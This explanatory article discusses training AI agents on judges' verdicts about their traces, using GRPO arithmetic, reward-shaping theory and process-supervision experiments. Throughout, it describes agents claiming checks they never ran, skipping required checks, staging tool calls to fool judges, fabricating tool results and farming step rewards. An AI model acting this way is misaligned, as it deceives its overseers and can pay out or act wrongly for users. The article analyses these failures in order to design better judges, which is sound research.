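# Training AI agents on judgements of their traces: distillation from event-grounded judges and the risks of rewarding the trace

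## Agents, traces and judges

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, and reading what they return. Each attempt leaves a trace, which is the ordered record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. Developers usually score an agent on the outcome of the task. Some researchers and developers now score the trace as well, using another model or a program as the judge, and train the agent on the verdicts. A trace contains much more information than a final answer, including whether the agent reached that answer in an acceptable way. But the agent writes much of its own trace, so training may improve the trace without improving the agent's work.

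### Who writes the trace

In training, the model inside an agent is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next outputs. *ProAS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, defines it as a distribution over the next action, given the task, the history of earlier states and actions, and the current state of the environment. A harness is the software around the policy that passes the model's tool calls to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record of one attempt.

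*Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, divides each step of a trajectory into an observation, reasoning and an action. This split is useful for training on traces because the parts come from different sources.

Nothing outside the model constrains what an agent writes in its reasoning, or chain of thought, and the agent can write a false sentence as easily as a true one. The same is true of its messages to a user. *Gaming the Judge* rewrote only the reasoning, leaving every action and observation unchanged, and this turned many judges' verdicts from failure to success.

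Observations come from the environment. They are the search results, database rows and error messages that the tools return, and the policy does not produce them directly.

Actions are harder to classify. An executed tool call is a real event and may have moved money, but the agent chose the call and wrote its arguments, so an agent can stage an action. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, and the tool returned "regular". The agent then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member. The transfer really happened, but the summary contradicted the profile the agent had just read. The benchmark gave this run full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and had not altered the database.

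The event record is the part of a trace that the environment logs: executed tool calls, returned data and changes of state. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, assembles this record from the execution trace, outside services' logs of the requests they received, and a snapshot of the environment after the run. Such records have gaps. Flynt (2026), whose *GroundEval* framework scores agents from their recorded tool calls, points out that information placed in the prompt beforehand leaves no retrieval event to inspect. It can also be unclear who wrote the returned data, because an agent that saves a note to a file and later opens the file gets its own words back as an observation.

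### One refund, three traces

Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds. Its instructions are to look up the order, check that it is eligible under the returns policy, and only then pay. A customer asks for $40 back on a kettle. The order is in fact eligible, and all three of the following traces end in the correct refund.

- **Trace A:** the agent looks up the order, calls the eligibility tool, gets back "eligible" and issues the refund.
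- **Trace B:** the agent looks up the order and issues the refund. It never checks eligibility and never mentions it.
- **Trace C:** the agent looks up the order, writes that it has checked the returns policy and that the order qualifies, and issues the refund. The log contains no call to the eligibility tool.

In traces B and C the agent was lucky. Had the order been ineligible, the same behaviour would have paid out anyway.

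An answer-only judge passes all three, whether it reads the agent's closing message or inspects the shop's database, because the refund exists every time. Anthropic's guide distinguishes an agent's statement that it has booked a flight from the existence of a reservation in the database. Checking the database would catch an agent that announced a refund it had never issued.

A judge that reads the trace but relies on the agent's account passes A and C, since each contains either a visible check or a statement that the order qualifies, and it fails B. The agent made the same calls in B and C, and the only difference is a false sentence in C, so the judge rewards the agent for adding that sentence.

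An event-grounded judge checks the log for an eligibility call on this order that was made before the payment and came back positive, and only trace A has one.

Runs like B and C occur in practice. Cao and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an agent for retail or airline service. Depending on the model and the domain, 27 to 78 per cent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one of six requirements on conduct. The errors included skipping a required check, as in trace B, and claiming an action that was not executed, as in trace C. These two errors were less common than the 27 to 78 per cent range, which also counts many misstatements of policy or data. Of the 32 flawed airline successes of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, 13 involved conduct against policy and 7 involved a mismatch between what the agent said and what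 it executed.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ-bench's successor and found 11 instances of a small-scale version of trace B, in which agents did arithmetic in prose where the rules required a calculator tool. Far more often, agents sent the user text and a tool call in the same message, which violates the protocol but is often harmless. A count of procedural violations is therefore of little use without knowing which procedures the agents broke.

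As for trace C, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong answers from 13 older models and found that the share with fabricated tool use ranged from zero to 42.5 per cent. The harness caused much of this. In 469 runs by proprietary models, no tool call was executed. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together. The harness gave priority to the answer and ended the episode before the call could run, so the answer stated the result the model had expected. A trace like C therefore does not prove an intent to deceive. Intent hardly matters for training, because rewarding the false sentence strengthens it either way.

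### What the judge is allowed to count

"Event-grounded judge" is a descriptive label, not an established term. It covers any judge that must base its verdict on the event record rather than the agent's own account. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use graphical interfaces, uses the term "evidence grounding" and calls its scoring "evidence-aware". *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment-aware", and Cao and colleagues use "procedure-aware". "Evidence-grounded" and "trace-grounded" are also in use.

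The judges use different methods, though their names don't show it. The judge in *EVIDENT* uses only screenshots captured during the run and never returns to the live website, so its verdict rests on evidence that the agent had at the time. For tasks on files, databases and office software, Shi and colleagues restore the environment to the state the agent left it in and have the judge, an agent with tools, inspect it. Inspecting the final state is a good way to check whether a file exists or a row has changed. In the refund case, it would establish that the order was eligible and that the money went out, but this is true of all three traces, so a judge needs the log of the run to distinguish A from C.

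A judge can be an ordinary program instead of a language model. In Flynt's framework, a program compares the agent's recorded calls with a human-reviewed contract that states what the agent must check and which sources it may use. The agent's hidden reasoning does not affect the score. Flynt calls a right answer "state-invalid correct" if the agent reached it from forbidden evidence or without the required search. Traces B and C are similar cases. The program can enforce only requirements that someone has put into machine-checkable form. It cannot assess whether the agent explained the refund clearly to an annoyed customer. Cao and colleagues use a model as judge for such matters, but experiments are needed to show how often model judges are right.

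*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of human ratings of judges, distinguishes a judgment (a category such as "error" or "no error") from a critique (a written explanation). A judge can give either for each step or for the final result. Trace-level judgement is a general term for a score, label or critique of the whole trace or its steps.

### From verdict to weights

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the final state. The best-known case is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developer trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct final answers in mathematics, code and logic, plus a prescribed format, and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks, both outcome-based and step-based, because it had seen reward hacking (a high score without the intended achievement) with such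 models in large-scale training. Where a reliable check exists, an outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it does not measure how the agent behaved. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes that benchmarks for tool use give the same score to an invented result and an honest report that the tool had failed if both lead to an incorrect answer.

A process reward depends on the steps taken. In the refund task, it might give some credit for the lookup, more for the eligibility check, and a penalty for paying without checking. The scores can come from a program, a judge, or a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a scheme that combines the two kinds of reward. Each turn gets credit for its own score and those of later turns, plus a share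 of the reward for whether the final database matched the target.

Reinforcement learning turns rewards into changes in the policy. The method that recurs in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for training agents. The policy attempts the same task several times: 64 times per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. A judge or a rule scores each attempt. The method then computes an advantage for each attempt *i*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

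advantage*ᵢ* = (reward*ᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the policy more likely to write what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in attempts with a negative one. Other terms in the training objective limit the size of each update and penalize drift from a reference copy of the model.

If we treat the three refund traces as one small group, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the rewards under the event-grounded judge are 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.33 and their standard deviation is 0.47, so trace A gets an advantage of (1 − 0.33) / 0.47 = 1.41, and B and C get −0.71 each. The table gives the advantages under all three judges.

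| Trace | Answer-only judge | Judge relying on the agent's account | Event-grounded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks eligibility | 0 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| B: never checks | 0 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| C: claims a check it never made | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 |

The answer-only judge gives every attempt the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If a fourth attempt had failed to pay at all, A, B and C would each have received +0.58, and the policy would have learned to issue refunds with or without a check. The judge that relies on the agent's account does harm because it reinforces the false claim in C as strongly as the real check in A. Variants of the method change the sizes of these numbers but not their signs. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a variant in which each trace counts once per turn in the average. If A took four turns and B and C took three each, the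 event-grounded judge would then yield +1.22 for A and −0.82 for B and C.

In its basic form, GRPO gives the same advantage to every word the model wrote in a trace, which *ProAS* calls the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". So the proper order lookup in C is reinforced or discouraged along with the false sentence. *ATOD* (2026), another paper on training agents, explains that the objective covers only the parts of the trace that the model generated, which excludes text from the environment. Training therefore acts directly on the agent's reasoning and actions, and can affect the observations only through those actions.

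Distillation is training one model to reproduce the outputs or preferences of another model, or of a better-informed copy of itself. DeepSeek-AI used it to transfer its large model's reasoning to several smaller ones. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from traces it produced itself, and the teacher supplies the target. *ATOD* applies this to agents. When the teacher is a judge, its verdicts can reach the student as rewards, as a filter on which traces the student imitates, or as written critiques. The filter is the simplest example of how a judge's errors carry over to the student. If a developer keeps every refund trace with a correct ending, the student trains on all three, including C's claim of a check that never took place, whereas an event-grounded filter would keep only A.

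An agent can still stage evidence that passes this filter. Suppose the eligibility tool takes the purchase date as an argument, and the agent enters a date that is sure to qualify. The log then shows a call, a positive result and then a payment, just as in trace A, and a judge that looks for this sequence will pass it. Gaming the judge this way takes more than writing a false sentence, but it earns the same reward as an honest check. The theory and the experiments therefore have to establish when training on trace-level judgements teaches an agent to do the work rather than only appear to do it.

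## What theory says about rewarding steps instead of results

Reinforcement-learning theory treats one run of an agent as a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ), a list of the states the agent was in and the actions it took. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, applies this to language-model agents by counting one turn as one step. The state is the whole history of observations and actions so far, and the action is everything the model writes in that turn, including its reasoning. An outcome reward and a trace reward are then two functions of the same trajectory:

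outcome(τ) = score of the final answer or final state

trace(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

Here r is the judge's score for one step. A judge that gives a single score to the whole trace also fits this form, because the last state contains the full history. In that case, r is zero until the last step.

The usual argument for step rewards is the credit-assignment problem. An outcome reward does not identify the steps that earned it, and basic GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit or blame. These errors average out over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but hard tasks may produce few successes. If a policy solves a task one time in ten, a group of eight attempts contains no success 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), and every attempt then gets an advantage of zero.

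Choudhury's remedy is to use the results of many runs to estimate the value of each step. The method collects the recorded runs that passed through a given state and action, averages their final rewards, and trains a process reward model to predict that average, so nobody has to label steps by hand. The average estimates the step's Q-value, which is the reward the agent can expect from that point on if it takes this action and then continues as usual.

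### Paying for every step

Adding up step rewards creates a new problem, because an agent can score higher by taking more approved steps than by completing the task. Suppose a developer gives a research agent a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for every search that the judge approves, and the judge approves any search that looks sensible. A run with three useful searches and a correct answer scores 1.3. A run with 20 sensible-looking but needless searches and no answer scores 2.0. If these two runs form a GRPO group, the failed run gets an advantage of +1 and the successful one gets −1.

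An agent that can easily find the answer would earn the most, 3.0, by making the 20 searches and then answering, so on easy tasks the harm is mostly wasted searches. The harm is greater on tasks that the agent usually fails, or where the searches use up the turns it needs to answer. Capping the number of rewarded searches at five would keep the step rewards below the reward for success, but the agent would still gain by making unnecessary searches up to the cap.

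Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short track. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back add up to +1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it would by finishing.

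### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that an agent cannot farm in this way. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is at most 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Over a run of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

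[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(s₁)

The sum telescopes because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving only the two at the ends. If the potential on Klassen's track rises by 3 with each position, a move forward gives a reward of −1 + 3 and a move back gives −1 − 3. The round trip therefore totals −2, the same as before the bonus.

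If every run ends in a state with potential zero, the bonuses total −Φ(s₁) whatever the agent does. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus except a rescaling of the original reward can make an inferior policy optimal in some environment.

For language-model agents, the main protection against farming is the condition that the potential is zero when the run ends. An agent's state includes its whole history, so repeating a search lengthens the history and never returns the agent to an earlier state. Suppose a developer sets the potential to 0.1 times the number of approved searches so far. Twenty searches earn 2.0 in bonuses, and the agent loses that 2.0 when the run ends and the potential drops to zero. If the developer leaves out this final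 deduction, the agent keeps the 2.0 and can again farm reward by repeating searches.

A better potential measures progress. In one of Ng and colleagues' test environments, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential estimates the remaining distance from the number of flags collected. The equivalent for an agent with tools would be the number of required facts that the event record establishes. Needless searches would earn nothing because they would leave that number unchanged.

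Shaping may or may not speed up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) examined Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects it with experience. It showed that adding the bonuses has the same effect as adding the potential Φ to the table before training starts. The potential is therefore a first guess at the Q-values, and a poor guess can slow learning. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary step rewards, although the potential-based terms were more robust to changes in their scale.

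The theorem holds for any fixed potential, including one from a mistaken judge. The judge's errors may waste training time, but they do not change which policy is best. The guarantee concerns only the best policy, however, and real training stops well short of that.

Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn faster from a result the developer already measures, but the guarantee also means that shaping cannot enforce conduct the result does not reflect. An outcome reward gives the same reward to all three refund traces, whether the agent checked eligibility (A), skipped the check (B) or falsely claimed to have made it (C), and potential-based bonuses leave the totals equal. A developer who wants A to earn more than C has to add another form of reward, which the theorem does not protect from farming.

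### Whether learning from results needs step labels

Step labels are expensive when people write them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes alone is not much harder than learning from step labels, although researchers had commonly thought it was. They compared two datasets of runs by an existing policy: a process dataset, which gives the true reward for every step, and an outcome dataset, which gives only the total of those rewards for each run.

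Their method splits the outcome dataset in half. On the first half, it searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It uses that function to fill in step rewards on the second half, then passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function misjudges the value of a policy π by at most a constant times

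√(n³ · C · log(K/δ) / N)

where n is the number of steps in a run, N the number of runs and K the number of candidate functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which π visits any pair of state and action more often than the policy that produced the data.

Surprisingly, C compares only single steps. The fit matches totals, so a function could fit well while scoring one step 0.3 too high and a later one 0.3 too low. A naive analysis would have to compare the frequencies of entire runs, and those ratios can be exponentially larger. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, and the new policy always picks the first. If those choices do not affect the later states, the largest ratio for a single step is 2, but the ratio for the whole run is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

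The proof avoids the larger number because many runs pass through the same states. Runs that share a middle state combine different beginnings with different endings. When the reward for a beginning is too high, the ending will often not cancel the error, so it shows up in the run's total reward.

Jia and colleagues conclude that process supervision has no fundamental statistical advantage over outcome supervision, up to factors that are polynomial in the length of a run. They suggest that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms. Polynomial factors can still be large. Going by the bound, if runs are four times as long, 64 times as many runs are needed for the same accuracy.

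How much of this applies to agents depends on whether the assumptions hold. The runs must be independent and collected in advance, but GRPO generates new runs as the policy changes, a case Jia and colleagues leave open. The set of candidate reward functions must also contain the true one. Coverage is a bigger difficulty. Jia and colleagues note that when the state is all the text so far, coverage of single steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole runs. The same happens under Choudhury's definition of an agent's state, so C may be so large that the bound guarantees very little.

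The theorem's most important assumption is that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. Suppose the developer cares about the eligibility check but records only whether the refund was correct, and every order in the data is eligible. The recorded results then contain no information about the value of the check, however many runs there are. Because the theorem compares two ways of recording the same reward, it weakens the case for using step labels to help an agent learn from results, but not the case for labels that add information missing from the result. It also does not cover a judge's step scores, which may differ from the true rewards.

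Jia and colleagues also asked which step rewards a developer can safely derive from outcomes. They proved that adding up Q-values can produce a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. It is safe to add up advantages instead, where an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the result expected before the agent took the action. Suppose an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success makes ten searches that leave the chance unchanged. It would receive 0.9 for each search if rewarded by Q-values and nothing if rewarded by advantages. Using advantages is again potential-based shaping, because an advantage is the step's own reward plus the expected change in a potential, which here is the result expected from each state.

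Choudhury's process reward model predicts Q-values but avoids this particular failure, because the training compares actions available in the same state, where Q-values and advantages rank them the same way, and does not add up scores along the run. Even so, in one experiment the process reward kept rising while the success rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent.

The guarantee for advantages requires estimates that are accurate on average over data that covers whatever the new policy does. Training can move the policy to where the estimates are wrong. If a judge errs on a kind of trace that the old policy produced in 1 run out of 100, the new policy can learn to produce it every time. Its coverage ratio is then 100, and the ratio has no upper limit if the old policy never produced such traces.

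### When a score can be hacked

A judge's score is a proxy for what the developer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total that policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

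J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth 2. A judge's rubric can go wrong in the same way when it leaves out items that together matter more than the ones it includes.

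The main theorem is that two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the reward for the pair times how often the policy visits it. Each reward function therefore has a direction of steepest increase in the space of visit frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small change in the policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The result still holds if the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under one of the rewards, because such a change is still possible.

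Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies, there are unhackable pairs of reward functions that rank the policies differently. But training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, which looks more like the case where this guarantee doesn't hold.

Under this definition, practically every judge is hackable, because a single misranked pair of policies is enough, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to reach them. The definition therefore does not help a developer choose between judges. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their proofs also assume a finite environment.

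A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what a developer would worry about. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

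### Mixing the outcome with the trace score

A developer who distrusts both rewards can combine them as (1 − w) · outcome + w · trace, with a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose training could lead to either of two policies. The honest policy scores 0.6 on outcome and 0.7 on trace, since real work includes dead ends that a judge may mark down. The staging policy arranges its log to suit the judge. It scores 0.95 on trace but only 0.4 on outcome. Their mixed rewards are:

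honest: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.7w = 0.6 + 0.1w

staging: 0.4(1 − w) + 0.95w = 0.4 + 0.55w

The two are equal when 0.2 = 0.45w, so staging wins once w exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44.

| Weight on trace (w) | Honest policy | Staging policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Even an equal split between outcome and trace favours staging here, by 0.675 to 0.65. Whether this counts as hacking under the later definition depends on the original model's outcome score. If that score was 0.5, a reward that leads to the staging policy has made the model worse. If it was 0.3, the same reward has improved the model and the definition is not met, even though the honest policy would have been better still.

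The threshold is the honest policy's lead in outcome score divided by the sum of that lead and the staging policy's lead in trace score. A developer cannot calculate it before training because it depends on what the policy will learn about the judge. If the staging policy finds enough of the judge's errors to score 1.0 on trace, the threshold falls to 0.40. If it also raises its outcome score to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25. A weight that was safe at the start of training may therefore become unsafe later.

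Multiplying the two scores makes staging less attractive. If the scores are independent across runs, the honest policy's average reward is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the staging policy's is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Because the trace score is at most 1, the product can't exceed the outcome score, so even perfect staging would get only 0.40. In the refund example, if an event-grounded judge gives traces B and C zero, they get no reward for the correct refund. Staging can still be the better strategy, however, because with an outcome score of 0.45 its average reward would be 0.43, slightly more than the honest policy's.

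Independence is also a doubtful assumption. If both scores are simply pass or fail, the expected product is the share of runs that pass both, which could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60 for the honest policy and from 0.35 to 0.40 for the staging policy. The honest policy scores well above the staging policy if real checks both raise the judge's score and lead to success. It can score lower if the judge tends to reject successful runs that took an unusual route.

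The product also loses much of the help with credit assignment. Every failed run gets a reward of zero, however good its steps were, so the policy again learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail. The weighted sum would still have ranked those attempts by their traces.

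## Experiments on process supervision, from mathematics to agents

Researchers first compared process and outcome supervision of language models on school mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can check every line of the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man would use in two days if he used six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

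The researchers trained some models to imitate human-written solutions, which supervises every step. They trained others by reinforcement learning (RL) on final answers alone. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the next round of training used only those with the right answer. They also built two reward models. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels for training. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

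| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
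| Imitation, then RL on the process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitation did, but more of them came from faulty working. The trace error rates are approximate. Raters judged 200 solutions per model, and the 12.4 per cent in the table would fall to 2.1 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake, or rise to 22.8 per cent if one were enough. The differences among the last four rows are therefore too small to interpret.

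The outcome reward model did surprisingly well on trace error, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other domains, bad conduct can improve the result, or at least not harm it, as in refund traces B and C.

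The last row of the table comes from an early attempt to train a policy against a process reward model. At each step, the policy proposed 96 candidates, the reward model picked one, and the policy continued from there. The policy then trained on the finished solutions. Compared with using the reward model only for selection, this training lowered final-answer error from 14.1 to 12.9 per cent and left trace error about the same, so there was no sign of gaming. But the test was mild, because training lasted five rounds and the researchers kept the round with the lowest final-answer error, which would have excluded any round in which gaming had made the answers worse.

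### Selecting among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), used MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and collected about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human labels for steps in model-written solutions. To make the labels more useful, they mainly showed annotators "convincing" wrong solutions, which reached a wrong answer but scored highly under the current process reward model. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this selection made labels 2.6 times as efficient.

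The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. For each test problem, a generator wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. The process model's choice was right on 78.2 per cent of problems, against 72.4 per cent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the three methods were right on 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 per cent, respectively.

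The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which makes it harder to attribute the difference in their performance to the type of label. The outcome model had about ten times as much data, but the process model had the carefully selected wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large process model, instead of human annotators, labelled the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Reward models trained on the step labels were still better at selecting solutions. Lightman and colleagues attribute the smaller difference between the two methods in Uesato and colleagues' experiment to its small number of step labels.

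*Let's Verify Step by Step* used its reward model only to select among solutions from a fixed generator, not to train the generator. Unlike training, selection limits how much harm the reward model's errors can do, because choosing the best of N solutions can make any particular solution at most N times as frequent. If the generator writes a certain misleading solution once in a million attempts, that solution will be chosen at most 0.19 per cent of the time when selecting from 1,860 solutions.

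Even for selection, a scorer may work poorly on unfamiliar problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that process scores tracked correctness less closely on benchmarks other than GSM8K and MATH, which had supplied the scorer's training problems. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested models that refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word. On problems from MATH, an outcome scorer trained on GSM8K chose a correct solution about 7 per cent of the time, no better than a single random attempt, although 54 per cent of the problems had at least one correct solution among 32. Guiding the model with process scores raised accuracy from 11 to 15 per cent as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. An outcome scorer trained on MATH beat process guidance by almost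 10 points, so familiarity with the type of problem mattered more here than whether the scorer judged steps or outcomes.

### Estimating step labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) avoided the cost of human labels by using estimates from rollouts, which are attempts to finish a solution from a given point. To label the third step, for example, a model writes eight continuations from that step. If six reach the known answer, the step gets a label of 0.75.

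On MATH, reward models trained on these automatic labels selected better solutions than reward models trained on PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that this is because its dataset was four times as large and its labels came from solutions similar to those the reward model would later score, whereas the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4.

Rollouts need no annotators, but they take a lot of computation. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) sampled 15 solutions per problem and 8 rollouts per step. At ten steps per solution, that makes 1,200 rollouts per problem. The labels can also be crude, because some methods mark a step as good if any rollout succeeds. With 16 rollouts, a step that leaves a 5 per cent chance of success would be marked good 56 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

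Rollout labels are also limited because they measure whether the model can still reach the answer, whereas human labels measure whether the step is right. More computation would not remove this limitation. A careless step gets a high rollout label if the model usually corrects it later. The false claim in trace C also gets a high label, because the refund turns out to be correct.

### Training against process scores

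DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developer found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Its other reasons were that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a retraining pipeline. These reasons reflect the developer's experience, not a controlled comparison.

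R1-Zero, the version trained without a learned reward model, improved its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Step rewards were therefore not necessary for large gains where a program could check the answer. DeepSeek-AI used learned reward models to make R1 helpful and harmless on general requests, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training on their scores may lead to reward hacking.

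In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) traced much of the gaming to the way reinforcement learning adds up step scores. Suppose a process reward model scores the three steps of a sound solution at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. A wrong solution has ten trivial steps scored at 0.9 each and one fatal mistake scored at 0.1. The totals are 2.6 and 9.1, so the sum favours the wrong solution. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum, so that a step's value is the lowest score from that point on. The two solutions then score 0.8 and 0.1.

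In their experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum reached about the same accuracy as training on checked answers. The minimum reduced gaming but did not eliminate it, and adding a small share of rewards for checked answers helped further. A policy could still exploit the minimum by replying with one harmless sentence, which could score 0.95 without solving the problem because it contains nothing for the scorer to mark down.

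Lightman and colleagues selected solutions by multiplying their step scores. This shares the main advantage of taking the lowest step score, because one very low score pulls down the whole solution, and they found little difference between the two rules. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search*, the lowest score tracked correctness best of all the rules tested. A process reward model can therefore do well in a selection test and still fail in training if the training algorithm adds up its scores.

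*VeriGate* (2026), a paper on step-level supervision for GRPO, raises the same concern. It says that process reward models improve credit assignment but warns, citing earlier studies, that a policy can exploit their systematic errors. It therefore considers them problematic as the primary reward.

### Two methods called AgentPRM

In agent tasks, it is often unclear what a correct step would be. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then goes back, losing almost nothing. Their method, published in November 2025, is called *AgentPRM*, the same name as a method Choudhury published that February. Both methods score an action by the chance that the agent will eventually succeed, but they estimate that chance differently.

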